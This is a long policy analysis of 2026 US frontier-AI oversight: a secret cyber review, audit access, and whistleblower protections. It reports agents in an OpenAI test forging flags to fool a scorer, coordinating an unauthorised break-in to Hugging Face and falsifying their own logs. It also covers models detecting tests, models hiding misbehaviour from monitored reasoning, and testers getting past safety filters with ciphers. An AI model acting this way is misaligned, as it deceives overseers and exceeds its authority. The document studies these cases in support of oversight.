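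How the threshold is defined could matter as much as how high it is set. Suppose a leading company's model reaches a dangerous level of hacking skill this year, and a smaller company's model reaches the same level next year. A fixed threshold would cover both. A threshold defined as the state of the art might miss the later model, because the best models would be more capable by then. Criminals could still do about as much damage with it, unless defenders had fixed the flaws in the meantime. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to disagree about what "state of the art" means.

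Outsiders don't know what happens if the 30 days run out before the two sides agree. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but the Brennan Center expects that a company doing so would fear legal and financial retaliation. The arrangement also lacks most of what Mark and Scher thought would help an approval law survive in court. It has a deadline, but any standards are secret, and because the scheme is voluntary, it produces no formal refusal for a developer to challenge in court.

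### Would the review notice a misaligned model?

Nothing on the public record shows that it would. The order's only test measures cyber capability, and the leaked parts of the framework are also about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes giving a model human values, to AI security, which means protecting it from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

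The two subjects overlap because a misaligned model that is good at hacking can do more harm than one that isn't, so a cyber score helps to estimate how bad an alignment failure could be. In July, Mitchell reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its strongest models had broken out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A cyber benchmark could have shown in advance that the models were able to do this. To learn whether they would try, testers need different experiments, in which they observe what a model does when it has an opportunity to attack something but nobody has told it to.

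Government testers may be running such experiments under CAISI's agreements with developers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but the order does not mention this as a condition for release. Outsiders cannot check CAISI's results because, as Hickok notes, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments shortly after the order. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that "we wouldn't know" if companies were building harmful capabilities and governments were using them.

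The public may also assume that a model is safe because it passed the government's review, when the reviewers may have tested only how well it can hack.

### Licensing without a law?

Critics on the left and the right think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the president now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. (Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the one in Lawfare, so they count as one critic.) On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice and cited the events of June as proof. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune, in *Washington is keeping its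 AI rulebook private* (2026), that he expected a more arbitrary and burdensome system than the Biden administration's.

Their case depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI said its decision was the best way to work with the administration toward wider access. But industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if somebody raised a safety concern afterwards. If companies are afraid to skip the review, it works much like a licence, even if it isn't called one in the order.

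Some critics go further and suspect retaliation. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the export action as a continuation of that dispute, which allies of the administration deny. The request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, is some evidence for the denial, but Anthropic received an order rather than a request. There may have been a good security reason for the difference, but without published criteria nobody outside the government can check whether the reason was security or retaliation.

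The government could also abuse its control over early access. The Center for American Progress imagines it secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election, or delaying one company's model to help a rival in which the president's family had invested. No evidence has emerged of either, but the order would not obviously prevent them. The company involved might have little reason to complain. Just Security argues that leading developers gain from a system that makes them the government's partners and keeps competitors out. The NSA, which decides which models are dangerous, also wants to use them. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One, it is already using a version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

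Supporters of the arrangement begin with the danger, which most critics accept. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, and a short head start lets security teams repair hospitals' and banks' systems before criminals have the same tool. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the order as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is also valuable because a mandatory system would need some way to measure when a model had become dangerous. VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but still calls the government's approach smart and proactive.

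Some critics object mainly to the lack of public rules, and to the lack of anyone outside the executive branch who could correct a mistake, rather than to the power itself. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer notes that Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

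There is a good case for keeping the test secret. Hickok, a critic, concedes that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attack methods the government can and can't detect. A published threshold would also let a developer train a model to score just below it. But the Congressional Research Service warns that a secret review gathers sensitive details of many companies' models in federal computer systems, which makes those systems a target.

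The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework. The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. An attacker would learn little from the criteria for trusted partners, the length of their access or the steps for disputing a decision, though a rival developer or a congressional committee would learn a good deal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal to publish "baffling", and Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) could not establish whether officials had a security reason or simply did not want outside experts to comment. Officials could remove any parts that reveal how the test works and publish the rest. They have already shared the details with at least six companies, according to The Morning Dispatch.

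## What can outside evaluators still examine and publish?

As far as outsiders know, the government's review of frontier models measures only hacking ability, and officials publish none of the results. So anyone who wants to know whether a model is misaligned must rely on its developer or on external evaluators to whom the developer gives access. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with such evaluators in 2026. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

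### What an audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from more than twenty organisations, defines an audit as checking a developer's safety and security claims, and comparing its practices with relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Testing only the public product doesn't meet this standard. Auditors should be able to see the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power and the records of who approved what, and to interview staff. The last three matter most for power concentration, because an auditor who can only question a model can't learn that a few executives are using it in private.

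The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, and their conclusions cover one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Only at level 4 could they rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal puts the best existing practice at level 1, recommends that the leading developers reach level 2 soon, and says that nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

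How much more access helps depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) built small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the depth of access (ℓ), the number of queries (n), and the size of the auditing network (p), which represents computing power. At ℓ = 0, the auditor sees only the model's answer. At ℓ = 1, it also sees the probabilities behind the answer. From ℓ = 2, it sees the model's hidden layers, the stages of its internal calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score that any of their designs achieved with those resources. If a combination with deeper access but fewer queries gives the same P as another, an auditor can substitute access for queries without losing accuracy.

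They tried this on three tasks:

- Measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access.
- Catching a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input in place of its real answer. Deep access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most.
- Detecting lies by language models. The first hidden layer that the auditor could see made the big difference. For kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did.

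A company that wants to protect its internals could sometimes give auditors more queries instead. But this substitution fails when the auditor has most reason to distrust the company. The experiments used small classifiers and four open language models, so the number of extra queries needed to make up for less access may be different for frontier AI. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary access did not.

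Companies can restrict everything an auditor needs without any help from the government. Classification adds restrictions that the company cannot waive.

| What an auditor needs | How a company can restrict it | What classification adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Offer only the public version, or answers without internals | Only cleared auditors can test a classified version |
| Documents and logs | Withhold them as trade secrets | Records that quote classified material become classified too |
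| Staff | Limit who may talk, or listen in | Employees risk prosecution if they tell an uncleared auditor |
| Queries and computing power | Cap the auditor's use | Auditors have to work on approved machines |
| Time | Grant access just before release | Auditors wait for clearances first |
| Freedom to publish | Redact or approve reports | The government reviews anything a cleared auditor writes about the work |

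Clearances also reduce the number of people who can examine a model, because the government normally gives them only to US citizens. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that the number of evaluators matters because some can draw dangerous behaviour out of a model when others can't, and some notice errors of method that others miss.

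Secrecy hinders replication even more. A scientist who doubts a published result can repeat the test, but to check a classified one, they must first learn that it exists and then get permission from the agency that produced it.

Foreign reviewers may lose access to models even without classification. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

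### What METR found at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. No law required an outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 makes developers report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. OpenAI nevertheless invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

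The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
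- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had encouraged them, a question OpenAI asked for.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company was investigating itself. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigation therefore focused on the agents and hardly examined the company's decisions. A similar agreement would not help anyone discover executives misusing a model.

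OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more material but could not search the company's records themselves. They could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. Even OpenAI's researchers could no longer use it, so no second team could check how it behaves.

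Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators had AI agents read them. To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each had come from. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another through a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks. The test required them to break into a program through one particular flaw, and the test's creators estimate that this cannot be done for 30–40% of the programs. Within hours, the agents worked out how to forge the "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. They believed, wrongly as far as METR could tell, that the scoring program would check their transcripts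 and reject a forged flag.

Hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the scorer. One agent assigned jobs to the others. Some recruited volunteers for experiments that would give the group useful information but might make the volunteers fail their own tasks. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their assignment.

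Some agents also learned to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were small, obvious trials, and it could not rule out subtler ones. Falsified records could mislead any audit that relies on logs, including a classified one.

The extra visits made a large difference. OpenAI originally planned for two days, and at first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added 1,196 that it found with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Until the last visit, which the two-day plan would not have included, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project. They then discovered that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had been handing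 out the jobs.

OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. OpenAI also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions.

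Readers have to trust METR about that. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

Another weakness of the method was that the AI agents reading the transcripts often took the side of the agent they were reading about. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. One reader described an attack without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

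Commentators disagreed over whether to praise the openness or criticise the terms. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found METR's far more revealing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes.

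Both reactions are reasonable. The investigators learned a lot about a serious case of misalignment, but only because OpenAI chose to let them in and then invite them back. They arrived 16 days after the attack ended. If the agents had been working on a classified network, investigators without a clearance would probably have had to wait longer.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, listed conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have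 "editorial independence".

In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. The Reuters report appeared a few days after OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company had objected to how they communicated with METR.

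The companies fear that an evaluator working inside one of them will take trade secrets to another. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Both measures would protect secrets but weaken the evaluations, because staff may say less when a colleague is listening, and no evaluator could compare two companies' practices from the inside.

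Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve what new evaluators write until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

The hardest cases are facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such facts lead to arguments and redactions. For example, OpenAI cut details from the METR report about how the main model was trained. Those details might be valuable to a competitor, but they might also help it avoid training a model that behaves the same way.

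All these limits are commercial. If a company could also cut a finding by calling it sensitive for national security, an evaluator without a clearance would find that reason harder to dispute.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is paying for the work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice but argued that the agreements give less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. More freedom to publish would help with concerns about both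 the companies' role and these ties, since readers could judge the work and worry less about who did it.

### The end of CAISI's public reports

The government's own testers used to publish some of their results. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and its British counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones.

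In early June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to *Wall Street Journal* interviews with several people familiar with the matter. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports had still not resumed in November, when the Associated Press looked into the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

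*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes a weak institution. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since then. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office.

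Critics fear that the White House or the industry could get findings changed or toned down. Others think a centre closer to the president might get more money and attention. Both could happen, and without public reports it would be hard to tell whether the extra attention had come with softer findings. An informal arrangement also gives Congress less to examine than a written order would.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold reports on unreleased models, or details of how a safeguard fails, than to withhold reports on public models. A report on which model is best at hacking could help criminals choose one, but they can already test public models themselves. Security concerns therefore don't explain a halt to all public reports.

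CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a separate testing platform in July. It will grade models' performance in selected areas using data that developers have not seen elsewhere, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The performance scores may be useful, but they would not replace reports on safety.

### What a published warning is worth

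When findings stay secret, other developers can't learn from them either. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In March CNAS warned that training a model to suppress those signs can hide the misbehaviour without stopping it, and that government buyers could encourage such training by penalising developers whose models show the signs. Because the warning drew on research that OpenAI had published, agencies and rival developers can already act on it.

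Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model might then mention fewer shortcuts while taking as many as before. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would think the model was improving, when it was becoming harder to monitor.

If the developer in this invented case published its mistake, other companies could check their own training for the same error. They wouldn't need its weights, code or data, and a thief or a hostile state would gain almost nothing from the disclosure. If the developer kept quiet, others could repeat the error and mistake the result for progress.

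Developers publish some unfavorable findings about their own models. CNAS cites Anthropic research on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Learning to cheat could lead to sabotage and deception in other settings, and standard safety training made the models look aligned on familiar prompts but left them misaligned on other tasks. Still, developers choose which problems to disclose, and an outside evaluator with access only to the finished model might never discover that a problem came from training.

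### Models on classified networks

Outsiders know the least about what models do inside national security agencies. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now runs commercial models on the classified networks it calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Developers have reportedly trained models further on Pentagon data, so a model in military use may differ from every version that outside evaluators have tested.

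A developer normally learns how its model misbehaves by reading records of its use. On a classified network, a transcript that quotes a secret document is also secret. The developer's safety staff can read it only if they have clearances and a need to know, and if the agency shares it. An uncleared evaluator can't read it. The agency using the model therefore has much of the responsibility for noticing misalignment, but it may have few people trained to recognise it.

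CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military and intelligence work than elsewhere. Conflict produces situations that were not in a model's training. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but this work can require secrecy, deception and force. A model has to learn when these are permitted without also using them on its own operators.

Ordinary tests may miss the problem, because models increasingly detect them. On some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. CNAS therefore wants agencies to build realistic copies of their own systems for testing. Secrecy may help, since only people inside the agencies know what a convincing copy would look like.

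CNAS also wants agencies to:

- make alignment a subject of CAISI's testing
- run exercises in which a team plays a model that is working against its operators
- buy models from at least two developers, so that one flaw does not affect everything
- support several independent evaluators and stop relying only on developers' claims
- give clearances to outside experts in advance, so that they can help in a crisis.

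Clearing experts in advance would deal with the delay that would have shut out the METR team. It would not let them publish.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest treating a model like an employee who might betray the organisation. An insider risk involves both authorised access and actions that damage national security, whether deliberate or not. A model can meet both conditions, but most of the government's rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", and may not cover software. The researchers recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, watching it continuously and blocking harmful actions, and adding further controls in case a model gets past both. They also want rules on which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in laboratory tests doesn't prove that a model will do the same in use.

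These measures would help agencies find a model that disobeys them, but would do little about a model that obeys an official who is breaking the law, because an insider-threat programme looks for actions the organisation does not want. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by a model among the dangers, since a model that reports what it has seen could leak secrets. There are good reasons not to let a model decide on its own whether to report. But if AI replaces staff who might have objected, and the agency trains the AI not to object or blocks it from doing so, people outside the agency have one less way to learn of an abuse.

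### Do developers share more when nothing will be published?

Supporters of closed testing reply that evaluators see more when they promise to keep their findings confidential, because a developer that expects every weakness to appear in the news will show them as little as possible. METR's worry about scaring companies off suggests it partly agrees.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) gives several examples of what confidential access can achieve. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and the British AI Security Institute non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. Government testers found ways around them, including messages in cipher and methods that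 worked on almost any request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Publishing those methods before the companies had fixed the filters would have been reckless.

But the companies or the testers later made the outlines of this work public, which is why Charnock and colleagues can cite it. The examples support keeping the details confidential, and perhaps delaying publication. They don't show that developers would have refused access if they had known a summary would follow. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 unedited transcripts for a report that both sides intended to publish, although OpenAI may have been more willing because it had the right to redact the report. Nobody seems to have compared what developers share under different rules, so it is unknown how much the rules affect what they share.

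Charnock and colleagues favour having developers publish general summaries and share sensitive details privately with regulators or trusted evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes redacted reports for the public and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Some technical methods might also let an auditor confirm a claim without seeing the secret information behind it.

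Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose some information that is hardly sensitive, including roughly how many employees can use an unreleased model, how senior they are, and which uses the company forbids. None of this would help anyone copy the model, and outsiders would learn how small the group in control of it is.

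## What may an employee who knows a secret lawfully report?

When a developer withholds information from evaluators, its own staff may be the only people who can reveal it. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, but its written reasoning shows that it recognised the test and hid an ability to attack computer networks. The developer leaves this out of its safety case. Three people know about it: an engineer on the developer's safety team who has no security clearance, a cleared colleague who works on a classified government contract, and a government evaluator.

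Different laws protect each of them. The colleague's and the evaluator's protections depend largely on whether the agency involved belongs to the intelligence community, the group of federal agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA.

| Who knows | Whom they may tell with legal protection | Who hears a complaint of retaliation | What they risk by going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety engineer, no clearance | Managers, California's attorney general, a federal authority | A California court | Dismissal and a lawsuit over confidential information |
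| Cleared engineer, ordinary Pentagon contract | The inspector general; Congress and others if the information is unclassified | The inspector general, then the agency head, then a federal court | Prosecution and loss of the clearance, if the information is classified |
| Cleared engineer or evaluator working for the NSA | Superiors, inspectors general, the congressional intelligence committees | Inspectors general, but no court | The same |
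| Evaluator at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | The inspector general and the Special Counsel; Congress, with one large exception | The Special Counsel, then an employment board, then an appeals court | Often nothing if the information is unclassified; prosecution if it is classified |

### The engineer without a clearance

No official has classified what this engineer knows, so the main obstacles to reporting it are the company's confidentiality rules and the fear of dismissal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended clear protections for whistleblowers, and California included some in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

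SB 53 protects only those employees of a frontier developer whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate it, or make them sign away the right to do so. The safety engineer qualifies, but a programmer on another team who came across the same test log might not. The programmer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

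The engineer also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One concealed hacking skill might not pose such a danger. A breach may be easier to report, because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company has published a reassuring account of the test, the engineer can report that account without showing that a disaster is likely.

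Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents for national-security reasons, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A state law can't authorise anyone to disclose information that federal law keeps classified, so SB 53 would do little to help the colleague on the classified contract.

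A report to the attorney general could still be valuable. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An employee who knew about other incidents could lawfully tell the state about those that met SB 53's conditions.

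A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors across the country, whatever their jobs. They could report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal the technology, so the bill would help protect secrets too.

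The bill would protect reports to managers, federal regulators, law enforcement or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department took too long. Because the bill protects only lawful acts, it would not let an employee give classified information to someone who isn't entitled to see it.

Neither SB 53 nor the bill protects a disclosure to a journalist. Federal trade-secret law has a similar limit. It gives immunity to someone who confidentially passes a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who gives it to a newspaper. An engineer who did that could be fired and sued, but probably not imprisoned.

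### The engineer on a classified contract

If the company has a federal contract, section 4712 of title 41 may protect both engineers. PolicyRisk's *Enhancement of Contractor Protection From Reprisal for Disclosure of Certain Information* reproduces its text as of April 2026. The section forbids contractors from punishing employees for reporting, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees may report to members of Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, or the company's own investigators, and they can't sign away this right.

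An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct there. The inspector general normally has 180 days to report, and the agency head then has 30 days to order a remedy or refuse one. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without a decision, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. PolicyRisk also summarises the parallel law for Pentagon and NASA contractors, which protects reports to similar people and bodies.

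Both laws exclude intelligence work. Section 4712 does not apply if the employee's disclosure relates to an activity of an intelligence agency, or if the employee discovered the problem while working on that agency's contract. An engineer who adapts a model for an Air Force supply office could therefore take a retaliation claim to a jury under these laws, while one who adapts the same model for the NSA could not. Section 4712 also creates no new right to disclose classified information.

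The engineer on the NSA contract can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The act lets employees and contractors who intend to report an "urgent concern" to Congress take it to an inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). The term covers a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can contact the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

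Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. Congress banned retaliation against intelligence employees in 2014, in what is now section 3234 of title 50, and extended the protection to contractors in 2018. The section protects lawful disclosures to superiors, the Director of National Intelligence, inspectors general, and the intelligence committees or their members. It leaves enforcement to the president. An employee whose retaliation complaint fails can ask a panel of inspectors general to review it, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, which the agency head may reject.

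An employee who gives a secret to the press could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917. The act makes it a crime to give information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it, if the person disclosing it has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, and it is no defence that the disclosure served the public. The main provisions don't mention classification, but courts have required proof that the government closely guarded the information. The provisions therefore probably don't cover a company's own unclassified test result, though they could cover a classified assessment of the same model.

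### The government evaluator

An evaluator at CAISI has better protection than either engineer, at least on paper. Section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids federal managers from punishing an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee can disclose unclassified evidence to anyone, including a reporter, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure.

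The Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in the 2015 case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who told a reporter that the government planned to cut missions on long flights. The Transportation Security Administration had fired him because its regulations barred releasing such information. The court held that a regulation is not a "law" for this purpose. An agency therefore can't remove an evaluator's protection just by marking a finding as sensitive. But a criminal statute forbids federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation, and much of what CAISI learns comes from companies in confidence.

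If the finding is classified, the evaluator may still take it to the inspector general or to the Special Counsel, who investigates retaliation against federal employees. The evaluator may tell Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the finding and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources and methods. The NSA decides which models exceed the classified threshold. If it also classified the assessment, this provision would not protect an evaluator who took the assessment to a congressional committee, even though the evaluator works for the Commerce Department.

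Section 2302 doesn't cover the NSA's own evaluators, who have the same reporting channels as the engineer on the NSA contract. It also doesn't cover federal posts that the government has excepted from ordinary hiring rules because of their policy-making character.

The law also requires that a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion as the employee. That standard is fair for a falsified invoice. But specialists may disagree about whether a model's odd reasoning shows deception, and few observers with the right expertise would be allowed to see the records of a classified test.

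### How an agency can take away a clearance

An agency can end a cleared employee's career by taking away their clearance, without dismissing them. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a worker at a submarine base, partly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures but could not judge whether it was right to deny the clearance. The court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might betray a secret is a task for the executive branch.

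A federal appeals court later applied the Egan ruling to an employee who claimed that his agency had suspended his clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing, although Egan himself was not a whistleblower.

President Obama addressed the problem in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. According to the inspectors general's *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, the directive forbids agencies to restrict someone's access to classified information in reprisal for a protected disclosure, and the agency's inspector general hears complaints. Congress put a similar rule in section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Code defines "agency" there to include every executive agency as well as the intelligence services, so the CAISI evaluator has this protection too. But Congress expressly declined to provide for judicial review, so the executive branch still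 makes the final decision.

Section 4712 prohibits a contractor from retaliating against an employee even if a federal official asked it to, unless the official gave a binding order within their authority. If an agency revokes an engineer's clearance, the company has to take the engineer off classified work. It could probably defend itself by citing the agency's decision, which no court would review on its merits. That would matter in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario of a company and a White House that share a secret, because the law protects an employee least when both want that employee removed.

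### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The best-known recent dispute over AI employees involved no classified information, as far as the public record shows. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

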